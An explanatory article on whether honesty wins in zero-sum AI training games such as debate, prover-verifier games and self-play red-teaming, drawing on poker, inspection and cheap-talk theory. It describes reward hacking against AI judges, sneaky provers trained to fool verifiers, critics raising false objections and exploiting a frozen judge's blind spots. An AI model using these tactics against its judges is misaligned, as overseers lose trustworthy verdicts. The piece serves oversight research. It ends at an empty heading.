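# When honesty is a dominated strategy in zero-sum training games

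## What are zero-sum training games, and when would honesty lose in them?

In a zero-sum training game, two AI models compete for reward, and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In debate, the best-known example, two models argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. AI safety researchers study these games because they want to train models on work that people cannot easily check, and a rival rewarded for pointing out mistakes can do some of that checking. Whether having a rival makes honesty a winning strategy depends on the details of the game.

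These games train models with reinforcement learning. Each output a model produces gets a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A program can score arithmetic with known answers, but nobody has a program that can do the same for a literature review or a policy memo, so developers often ask a second model to judge the output and use its verdict as the reward. Judges make systematic mistakes, though, and a model that trains against one for long enough finds them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its only judge. The share of correct answers peaked early and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Winning reward through the judge's errors is called judge hacking.

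One proposed remedy is to add an opponent. Developers usually train both competitors through self-play, in which a single model plays both sides under different instructions, so its opponent is roughly as strong as it is. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites examples such as a safety game between an attacker and a defender, and small zero-sum games like tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a version of poker played with a three-card deck.

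### Who earns what in the three main set-ups

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Each agent maximises its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, without surveying every destination. Kenton and colleagues used a simpler version in which Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises the solution, and the judge votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum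 and has the same incentives as a zero-sum game. Penalties for bad formatting or overlong critiques apply to one player alone and are not part of the constant-sum reward.

Prover-verifier games are only partly adversarial. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original design, in which a weak but trusted verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and a stronger prover earns reward whenever the verifier says yes. Their rewards therefore conflict only when the true answer is no. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits the prover into two roles. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier for telling them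 apart. Only the sneaky prover and the verifier are opponents. A recent variant, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), leaves the solving to a separate model and has a faithful and a sneaky "translator" write up the proofs. Since the sneaky role is meant to deceive, the question about honesty in these games is whether the verifier learns to accept only the helpful prover's solutions.

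Self-play red-teaming pits an attacker against a defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker rewrites a starting prompt to disguise its intent, the defender answers, and a classifier scores the exchange. The defender is rewarded when its reply is harmless, and also when it refuses a harmful request or answers an innocent one. The attacker receives the negative of both rewards. Some starting prompts are deliberately innocent, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. Both players are also rewarded for keeping to the required format, and the attacker for preserving the starting prompt's intent, but these rewards are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the reward model would rate every reply safe. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger version,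 in which one attacker trains against a collection of defenders. In both versions, the counterpart of honesty is a safe and useful reply from the defender.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player does, or the probability of each action, in every situation the game can produce. A trained model under a given set of instructions amounts to a strategy. A payoff is the number a player ends up with. Conitzer's *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) uses a standard small game to show how much the outcome depends on who moves first. In each cell, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

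| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns Row one point more than Down whatever Column does, so Up strictly dominates Down. Column can work this out, so it expects Up and plays Left. Up and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

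If Row visibly and irrevocably commits to Down before Column moves, Column's best reply becomes Right, and Row earns 2 instead of 1. Optimal play between a leader who commits and a follower who responds is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Row can do even better by committing to play Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, since Column still prefers Right and Row's expected payoff rises to 2.49. Committing to a dominated move can therefore benefit a player, which matters for any designer who can fix a verifier's rule before the prover starts learning.

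The table is not zero-sum, since the payoffs add up to different totals. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee itself equals the least the other can hold it to, an amount called the value of the game. In matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the faces match, the value is zero and both do best to choose at random. Every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game yields exactly its value, and, as Conitzer notes, the best mixed strategy to commit to is the same as the equilibrium strategy. Moving first with a mixed strategy therefore gains a player nothing in a purely zero-sum debate, but it may gain a player a lot in a prover-verifier game.

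### Four ways for honesty to lose

An honest debater gives the answer it believes true and makes only arguments it believes sound. Honesty loses most plainly when it is strictly dominated, meaning that some dishonest strategy scores higher against everything the opponent might do. The role of Bob, the critic in the game of Kenton and colleagues, comes close to this. When Alice's solution is right, an honest Bob has to confirm it, and Alice then gets the votes. Bob scores higher if he raises an objection that sways even one vote in eight. Kenton and colleagues tried instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions, but instructions don't change the payoffs. A judge who never erred would give Bob no extra votes for a false objection, so how much honesty lowers his score depends on the judge.

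Honesty can also be absent from equilibrium without being dominated. Suppose an honest debater wins 90% of debates against a careless opponent and 30% against an evasive one, while a dishonest debater wins 80% and 40%. Dishonesty does not dominate honesty, because honesty wins more against the careless opponent. But the opponent always does better by being evasive, and dishonesty wins more against evasion, so the equilibrium contains no honest play. (Column's Right in the table above is similar, because it is the best reply to a move that Row will not make.) Anyone who tested such a game only against careless opponents would wrongly conclude that honesty is the better strategy.

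Some games have an honest equilibrium as well as others. In Anil and colleagues' model, if the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a verifier that ignores the prover can be in equilibrium, because neither side can start using proofs on its own. Having the verifier choose first removes this problem in their model. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give each player the same expected payoff, so if an honest and a dishonest equilibrium coexist, the reward does not favor the honest one during training.

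Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium leads to a true answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium gives correct answers to almost all questions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, go further by designing a debate, for a restricted class of problems, in which honest play is a dominant strategy, so one honest way of playing works whatever the opponent does. The earlier protocol guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and that reply could depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways.

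Finally, training may never produce honest agents even if honesty is the optimal strategy. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could cause this. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. One agent then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

Informal discussion often uses "dominated" for all of these, but strictly, a strategy is dominated only if some other strategy does better against every opponent. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Longer or better training might fix a failure to converge. If a dishonest strategy dominates, more training makes matters worse, and only changing the judge or the payoffs will help. A single training run seldom shows which problem it has. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, Bob's critiques grew long, and he won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's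 bias toward length. Long critiques may dominate short ones under that judge, or Alice may have learned too slowly to answer them.

### Honest answers and honest arguments

A game can reward a true answer without rewarding truthful arguments for it. Kovařík and Carey model a debate as an answering phase followed by an argumentation phase. Once both debaters have answered, the argument is a zero-sum game with its own value, and a debater choosing an answer only needs to compare those values. An answer is therefore worth whatever the most effective case for it can win, whether or not that case is sound. If a faulty proof of a true theorem persuades the judge better than the correct proof, optimal play produces the true theorem and the faulty proof. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge rules only on whether Alice's final answer is correct, not on whether her reasoning is, so a right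 answer with a bad derivation can still earn full reward.

Accurate arguments do not solve the problem either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater with many winning arguments can still choose which true claims to present, in what order and with what framing. In their formal model, a debater tilts its reports too slightly to endanger its win, and the tilt carries information about a matter the judge never asked about. The total information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their result is a mathematical proof of concept and does not show whether trained models would do this.

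### The claim behind debate

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent can win by refuting its weakest point. The game also does not force either agent to lie, since both may give the same answer. The researchers argued that if the claim holds, one can hope that in all Nash equilibria both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. One can also hope that some form of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting neural networks, finds approximate equilibria and stays near them, and that the resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained without such safeguards. The first hope, if correct, would mean that honesty is not dominated, that it appears in equilibrium, and that no dishonest equilibrium exists alongside it.

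They put all of this forward as hypotheses, supported by a mathematical analogy and an experiment. The analogy was with complexity theory, in which optimal debaters let a limited judge settle very hard problems. In the experiment, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, named different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier could name the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the liar name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games.

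This evidence supports only a narrower claim. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, so the game tested selective use of evidence, not fabrication. The experimenters also assigned the honest and lying roles beforehand and used a search algorithm to choose the moves, so no agent had to discover honesty through training. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, Amodei and Irving wrote that they had no theoretical guarantee that self-play would reach optimal play or correct statements.

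In one section of the original paper, Irving and colleagues also ask whether honesty is the best policy. They note that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one, and that some sound arguments rest on concepts the judge cannot understand. Elsewhere, they worry that if rewards count only wins and losses, a debater who is behind gains from anything that makes the outcome more random, which a lie may do.

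Recent tests have given the central claim conditional support at best. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried debate on code and logic problems and found that it improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position. The rebuttals, which the 2018 account relies on to expose a liar, made the verdicts neither better nor worse.

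## Why does good play with hidden information include bluffing?

Poker is the clearest example of a game in which honesty is undominated but is not an equilibrium strategy, because mathematicians have completely solved small versions of it, and the solutions include bluffing. A bluff is a move or claim that signals a stronger position than the player knows it has.

### A one-card betting game

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a game in which only one player has a card. With all stakes set at one unit, each player first puts an ante into the pot. Player 1 draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and looks at it without showing Player 2. Player 1 can then check, which ends the game, or bet another unit. After a check, Player 1 wins one unit with a high card and loses one with a low card. After a bet, Player 2 can fold and lose its ante, or call by matching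 the bet. If Player 2 calls, Player 1 turns the card over and wins two units if it is high or loses two if it is low.

Player 1 never does worse by betting a high card than by checking it, so its only real decision is what to do with a low one. Ferguson and Ferguson call checking every low card the "honest strategy" and betting every low card the "bluff strategy". The table gives Player 1's average winnings.

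| | Player 2 always folds | Player 2 always calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is honest** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Player 1 always bluffs** | 1 | 0 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. If Player 1 is honest, every bet means a high card, so Player 2 should fold. If Player 2 always folds, Player 1 should bluff. But if Player 1 bluffs, Player 2 should call, and if Player 2 always calls, Player 1 should be honest again. In equilibrium, both players therefore randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

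Suppose Player 2 calls a fraction *c* of bets. With a low card, Player 1 loses 1 by checking. If it bets, it wins 1 when Player 2 folds and loses 2 when Player 2 calls, for an average of (1 − *c*) − 2*c* = 1 − 3*c*. The two options are equally good when 1 − 3*c* = −1, so Player 2 must call two thirds of bets.

Now suppose Player 1 bluffs with a fraction *x* of its low cards. Since it bets every high card, there are *x* bluffs for each genuine bet. Player 2 loses 1 unit by folding. If it calls, it loses 2 to a high card and wins 2 from a bluff, for an average of (2*x* − 2)/(1 + *x*). This equals −1, the same as folding, when *x* = 1/3. Player 1 therefore bluffs with a third of its low cards, and one bet in four is a bluff.

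At this rate of calling, a high card earns 5/3 on average and a low card loses 1, so the value of the game to Player 1 is 1/3. The equilibrium strategy guarantees Player 1 that much whatever Player 2 does. Never bluffing guarantees only 0, because Player 2 can fold to every bet. The profit from bluffing comes from the high cards. A low card loses one unit on average whether Player 1 bluffs with it or not, but the bluffs give Player 2 a reason to call, and the calls let a high card win two units instead of one.

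Bluffing remains part of good play in this game when the stakes are higher or the game is longer. If the bet is twice the ante, Player 1 bluffs with half its low cards and Player 2 calls only half the time, because a mistaken call loses more. By Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas, adding a second one-unit round of betting raises the value to Player 1 from 1/3 to 3/5, and Player 1 then opens with a bluff on three fifths of its low cards. Bluffing is safest when Player 1 usually holds a high card. In the one-round game, if at least three quarters of the cards are high, Player 1 always bets and Player 2 always folds.

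### Why honesty is still undominated

An honest player earns 1/2 against an opponent who always calls, while the equilibrium bluffer earns 1/3 and a player who bluffs with every low card earns 0. Any bluff loses money against this opponent, so no strategy that bluffs can dominate honesty.

An honest player earns 1/3 against an opponent who calls exactly two thirds of bets, the same as the equilibrium strategy. The honest player falls behind only if the opponent notices the lack of bluffs and starts folding. A model trained against a fixed equilibrium caller would therefore get no signal in favor of either honesty or bluffing. Against an opponent that adapts, bluffing is part of competent play. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) found bluffing in a somewhat larger poker game, both in an agent that learned from reward and in an algorithm built on game theory.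 The learning agent bluffed less often but more successfully.

### When a rule fixes the rate of checking

Suppose Player 2 must follow a published rule and call a fixed share of bets, chosen at random. Player 1 then knows the probability of a call, and Player 2 can't adapt. If the rule is to call 60% of bets, Player 1 earns 0.40 on average by bluffing with every low card and 0.30 by playing honestly. If it is to call 70%, Player 1 earns 0.30 by bluffing and 0.35 by playing honestly.

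Let *G* be what a player gains from an uncaught lie and *L* what it loses from a caught one, both compared with being honest. If the player gets caught with probability *q*, a lie gains (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average, which is positive when *q* is below the crossover point, *G*/(*G* + *L*). Below this point honesty is strictly dominated, because the rule leaves only one opposing behavior and lying does better against it. Above it honesty is the best strategy, and exactly at it the two do equally well. In the betting game, a player with a low card gets −1 for checking, +1 for a successful bluff and −2 for a failed bluff. *G* is therefore 2 and *L* is 1, so the crossover point is two thirds, the same as the equilibrium calling rate.

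This is a simple case of a threshold that von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, derives for an inspector and an inspectee, such as a country bound by an arms-control treaty. His analysis also shows why it matters that the inspector can commit. Keep *G* at 2 and *L* at 1, and suppose each inspection costs the inspector 1 and each uncaught violation costs it 10. If both sides choose at the same time, the inspector inspects two thirds of the time and the inspectee violates 10% of the time. Some violations have to remain in this equilibrium, since an inspector who expected none would stop paying for inspections. If the inspector instead commits publicly to the same two-thirds rate, the inspectee stops violating, and the inspector's average cost falls from 1 to 2/3. (At exactly two thirds the inspectee is indifferent, but any slightly higher rate makes compliance strictly better.)

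Michael Maschler noticed this advantage in 1966. It lasts only while the inspector has inspections left. In von Stengel's model, the inspectee can count the inspections, and once the inspector has used them all, the inspectee commits every violation it still can.

A poker player has no reason to commit to calling 70% of bets. Doing so would make honesty the best strategy for Player 1, but Player 2 would lose an average of 0.35 instead of 0.33. This fits Conitzer's point that in zero-sum games, committing first to a mixed strategy gains nothing over equilibrium play. Calling that often makes sense only for someone who values honesty for its own sake, as the designer of a training game might.

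Under a fixed rule, a larger penalty also reduces the checking needed to deter lying. If *G* is 2, raising *L* from 1 to 8 lowers the threshold from two thirds to one fifth. In the betting game, by contrast, a bigger bet makes a failed bluff lose more, but Player 2 responds by calling less, which cancels the deterrent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which studied debates between people, predicts that a norm of penalising exposed lies will become more useful as debaters get stronger. The formula supports this if judges keep checking at the same rate and can tell when someone has really exposed a lie.

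### Three-card poker

Only one player has a secret in the betting game, but Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solves a game in which both do. Each player antes one unit and draws a card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3. The first player bets one unit or passes. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player can also pass or bet one unit. If both pass, the higher card wins the antes. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. The game's value to the first player is −1/18, a disadvantage Kuhn attributes to having to act first.

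The second player has only one optimal strategy. It bets a third of the time after a pass when it holds the 1, and it calls a bet a third of the time when it holds the 2. The second player therefore bluffs in every equilibrium.

The first player has a range of optimal strategies. It can open with a bet on the 3 as often as it likes, provided it bluffs with the 1 exactly a third as often. It can avoid bluffing only if it always passes with the 3 in the first round and waits for the second player to bet. Kuhn calls passing with the best card "underbidding". Every optimal strategy for the first player therefore disguises its hand at least some of the time, through bluffing, underbidding or both.

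Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. As the bet rises from one ante towards two, the second player bluffs more, from a third of the time to nearly half. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, bluffing stops. Suppose the second player holds the 1 and the first player has passed. At these stakes the first player passes with either the 2 or the 3, so each is equally likely. The first player always calls a bluff with the 3, which is certain to win. Even if the first player always folds the 2, a bluff with an ante of *a* and a bet of *b* wins *a* half the time and loses *a* + *b* the other half, for an average loss of *b*/2. Passing loses *a*, so bluffing is no better than passing when *b* is at least 2*a*.

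### Hiding what one knows over many rounds

A player can also mislead an opponent without signalling false strength, by acting as if it knew nothing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) traces the theory of this behavior to research on arms-control negotiations by Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns between 1965 and 1968. A country with secret information can use it for an immediate advantage and risk revealing it, or conceal it to gain more later. In the three researchers' basic model, two players repeat the same zero-sum game many times, and only one of them knows which of several possible games it is.

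*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example that can be described with two doors. Each door is equally likely to be the valuable one, and only Player 1 knows which it is. In every round, both players pick a door at the same time. Player 1 wins one unit from Player 2 if both pick the valuable door, and otherwise nobody wins anything. Player 2 sees which doors Player 1 picks but doesn't learn the payoffs during the game.

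In a single round, Player 1 should pick the valuable door, which earns 1/2 on average. In a long game, this reveals the secret, so Player 2 avoids that door from then on and Player 1 earns nothing more. If Player 1 instead ignores what it knows and tosses a coin every round, Player 2 learns nothing and Player 1 earns an average of 1/4 per round. This complete concealment is optimal when the game never ends. If the players know there will be only three rounds, Player 1 can toss a coin in the first two and use its knowledge in the last, for an expected total of 1. Using it from the start would earn only 1/2 in total.

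Sometimes the best policy is to reveal part of the truth. In another of Renault's examples, Player 1 earns nothing in the long run if it reveals either everything or nothing. It earns 1 per round if its opening move points to the true state three times out of four and it then keeps repeating that move. The move raises Player 2's confidence in the state it suggests from 50% to 75%. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to zero at 50% or 100% confidence, but not at 75%.

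Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such cases. Let *p* be the probability that Player 2 initially gives to one of two states, and let *u*(*p*) be what Player 1 can guarantee per round by ignoring its information. The value of the infinitely repeated game is then cav *u*(*p*), where cav *u* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. Its graph follows *u* where concealment is best and crosses any dips in *u* with straight lines. Each line represents a partial disclosure that moves Player 2's belief to one of the line's endpoints. For the two doors, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is already concave, so no disclosure helps. In the other example, *u* is 0 at one half but 1 at one quarter and three quarters, and the line between those two points gives the value of 1.

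The proof works because Player 2's beliefs cannot keep shifting by large amounts forever. Eventually Player 1 has revealed nearly everything its strategy will reveal, and from then on it can earn no more than *u* allows at Player 2's current belief. The theorem concerns long-run average payoffs. In a review of Aumann and Maschler's book, Sorin notes that in a game of *n* rounds the informed player can exceed the theorem's value by at most a constant divided by the square root of *n*, per round. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended the theorem to a wider class of payoffs and found that the informed player can still guarantee the same amount, but that the game may no longer have a value.

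The player who tosses coins withholds the one fact its opponent wants to know but makes no false claims, so a rule against lying would not change its behavior.

### How a judge differs from a poker opponent

A poker opponent has money at stake and adjusts to whatever the other player does. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge of a debate as part of the rules instead of as a player. This fits the experiments of Kenton and colleagues well, since they froze the judge throughout training. To the debaters, a frozen judge is more like the published calling rule than like Player 2. It doesn't check more carefully when lies become more common, so nothing on the judge's side limits how often debaters can gain by lying.

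A frozen judge is also more predictable than a random check, so a model can learn which errors the judge tends to miss, as happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic. The judge's detection rate therefore has to meet the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) for each kind of lie. Suppose *G* and *L* are equal, making the threshold one half, and a judge catches 90% of arithmetic slips but only 10% of unjustified steps. Its average detection rate may meet the threshold, but a model can still gain by sticking to unjustified steps. Random audits make this harder, provided the auditor can recognise the lie. If an audit detects a lie with a probability below *G*/(*G* + *L*), even auditing every answer will not make honesty the better strategy.

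A call in poker also reveals the card, which settles the bet. In debate, challenging a claim usually just leads to more argument, and the judge may side with the wrong debater. A poker player who calls against a strong hand loses an extra unit, whereas the critic in Kenton and colleagues' game faces no comparable penalty for attacking a correct solution.

Debate may have an advantage, however, because the opponent can know more. In Kovařík and Carey's basic model, both debaters know the true state of the world and hear every argument, while the judge doesn't know the true state. Neither debater can bluff the other, and a lie does worse than the truth if the opponent can point it out and the judge can then test the claim and penalise the liar. Such an opponent is like a poker player who always holds the 3. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with imperfect information as an extension, and real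 AI models are closer to that case. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic saw the finished solution but not the private reasoning behind it, and had to work out whether the answer was right. An opponent who is unsure can be bluffed, as Player 2 can.

The kind of concealment Aumann and Maschler studied applies to training only when the reward depends on several moves. If training scores each debate separately, a model gains nothing by keeping a secret for the next one. But in a debate with several turns, a debater may do better by holding an argument back until its opponent has no turn left to answer it.

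## Can two opposed debaters tell a judge anything useful?

Most of what a debater says carries no penalty in itself. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it carries no penalty and the listener cannot check it. Since the 1980s they have studied how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker has interests of its own. Their models give reasons for both pessimism and optimism about debate. Which reasons apply depends mainly on whether the debater with the false answer can make the same arguments as the debater with the true one.

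### How much a biased speaker reveals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who takes an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants an action equal to the truth, and the sender wants one higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wants.

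If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would overstate the truth by *b*, so exact reports cannot be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem was correct.)

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extended the model to two senders, and their 1999 working paper gives figures for the example. With a bias of 1/40, the most informative equilibrium has four intervals, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At each boundary, the sender must be indifferent between the actions on either side. If the truth is 0.1, for instance, the sender wants 0.125, which is equally far from 0.05 and 0.2, the midpoints of the first two intervals. With a bias of 1/9, only two intervals remain,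 and the receiver's average loss rises from 0.008 to 0.033, compared with 0.083 if the receiver knew nothing. By the same formulas, a sender whose bias is 1/4 or more conveys nothing.

Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, since there is nothing to learn from the messages and the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores them.

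When the sender's gain is exactly the receiver's loss, the sender's messages never help the receiver. The receiver can ignore every message and guarantee itself the payoff it would get without any information. The sender can hold the receiver to that payoff by sending the same message whatever the truth is. That payoff is therefore the value of the game, and every equilibrium yields it. In the two-door game, Player 2 would gain nothing from hearing Player 1 announce which door is valuable.

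The proof that talk between two opponents is useless does not cover debate, because debate adds a judge who wants the truth. Whichever answer is true, one of the debaters wants the judge to accept it.

### Consulting two biased experts

In Krishna and Morgan's model, two experts who both know the truth each advise a decision maker once, and the second hears the first's advice before speaking. No equilibrium reveals the truth in every case. If both experts want to push the decision the same way, the decision maker does best to consult only the less biased one. If they want to push it in opposite directions, consulting both can help a great deal.

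Suppose the first expert wants an action lower than the truth by 1/2 and the second wants one higher by 1/3. Either expert alone would reveal nothing, but together they can reveal the truth exactly whenever it is below 1/3. The first expert names a number. The decision maker follows it unless the second expert responds with a number at least 2/3 higher, in which case the decision maker follows the second number.

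Suppose the truth is 0.2 and the first expert reports it. The second expert, who wants 0.53, can accept 0.2 or object and push the action up to 0.87. Both are equally far from 0.53, so it has no reason to object. If the first expert says 0.1 instead, the second can object and get 0.77, which it prefers to 0.1. That is much higher than the 0.2 honesty would have produced, so the first expert tells the truth. The scheme breaks down when the truth is above 1/3, because an objection would have to push the action above 1, and no decision maker would choose such an action.

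The order of speaking matters too. If the expert with the stronger bias speaks second in this example, the only equilibrium is babbling. Krishna and Morgan restrict this result to equilibria in which a higher true value never leads to a lower action. If both experts speak at once, full revelation becomes an equilibrium, but it disappears if their knowledge contains even the slightest error.

Krishna and Morgan call an expert an extremist if, whatever the truth is, it prefers the action at its own end of the scale to the correct action. Two opposed extremists convey no information. In the working paper, they call this the "Crossfire Effect" and mention the television show *Crossfire*, which set a right-wing extremist against a left-wing one. A debater that must defend an assigned answer and earns reward only for winning is an extremist in this sense, because it wants the same verdict whether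 or not its answer is true.

Opposed experts can tell a judge more when a question has several dimensions. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proved that two experts can then generally reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates the method with a policymaker who divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. The policymaker uses the right-wing analyst's report to set education spending and the left-wing analyst's report to set military spending, then gives the rest to healthcare. Neither analyst has a reason to distort the figure their report sets.

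Ambrus and Takahashi also show when full revelation fails. Real spending cannot be negative, so two reports can contradict each other by adding up to more than the whole budget. The policymaker then needs a response that neither analyst would want to provoke. If the biases are large and point in different enough directions, no such response exists and full revelation is impossible.

A judge has little chance to use Battaglini's method in a debate over a single verdict. The method splits a question into parts, which helps if each expert is neutral about some part, but a reward for winning gives both debaters a stake in every part that affects the verdict.

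### Babbling in AI debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply the theory of cheap talk to language models. In their model, two debaters argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question. The judge first sees both debaters' initial responses, and *R*₀ is the lowest error rate it could achieve from those alone. The debaters then send messages, and each one's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its side.

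Chen and colleagues score competitive debate by the judge's worst-case error rate. The judge chooses a rule for turning messages into verdicts, and the debaters settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge under that rule. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 2.4 states that this error rate is exactly *R*₀, so the competitive incentive alone does not guarantee any improvement.

The score cannot be worse than *R*₀, because the judge can always ignore the debate. It also cannot be better, because the debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict. Whatever rule the judge adopts, the debaters have an equilibrium in which they argue the same way whether the true answer is yes or no, so the judge learns nothing about the answer from the debate.

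Chen and colleagues compare competitive debate with two other kinds. In consensus debate, the agents try to agree, which can filter out the most useful disagreements. In their own collaborative protocol, ColMAD, each debater's payoff is the amount of information its message adds about the right answer. They prove that collaborative debate does at least as well as consensus debate, which does at least as well as competitive debate.

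This ranking is unfair to competitive debate because it scores it at its worst equilibrium and the other two at their best. It also assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, but a training method would have to instill that motive. A trainer can measure how much a message reveals about the right answer only if the trainer knows that answer, which is possible for practice questions but not for the hard questions for which researchers proposed debate. Whether debate training should give up zero-sum scoring remains in dispute.

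### Competitive and collaborative debate in practice

To test the protocols, Chen and colleagues asked models to find errors in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether questions were answerable. Each task had 140 responses, and about 62% contained an error. The table shows average F2 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise missed errors more heavily than false alarms. The first model named in each row also acted as judge.

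| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
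| Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate scored 2 to 57 points lower than the better model working alone in every row. Competitive debaters misstated the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, so the judge missed many errors. The first two rows use the same two models, but the competitive score is 24 points higher when Llama is the judge, so the score depended a good deal on which model judged.

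The collaborative protocol's advantage over a single model is much smaller. Over ten runs, it beat the better single model by 2.6 and 2.1 points when the debaters were GPT-4o mini and Llama. GPT-4o mini and the weaker Mistral Small scored 79.4 together, less than the 81.0 GPT-4o mini scored alone.

Part of the gap between the protocols arises because the collaborative protocol skips the debate when the two models' first answers agree. The competitive one always holds a debate, so one model has to attack an answer that both consider right. When Chen and colleagues let competitive debaters skip those cases too, the competitive scores rose but stayed below the collaborative scores for every pair.

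These experiments provide little evidence about equilibria, because Chen and colleagues changed only the debaters' instructions and trained none of them. Collaborative debaters still defended an assigned answer, but they had instructions to adopt the opponent's valid points, quote their evidence, name a weakness in their own argument and state their confidence. The results show how existing models behave when told to win or to help, and training with a reward for winning could make those models better or worse.

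Most of these tests also paired two different models, unlike self-play. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini debate itself, it averaged 80.9 in collaborative debate and 61.2 in competitive debate, both below the 82.2 it scored alone. Much of the benefit of collaboration seems to come from combining models that make different mistakes.

### What the babbling proof leaves open

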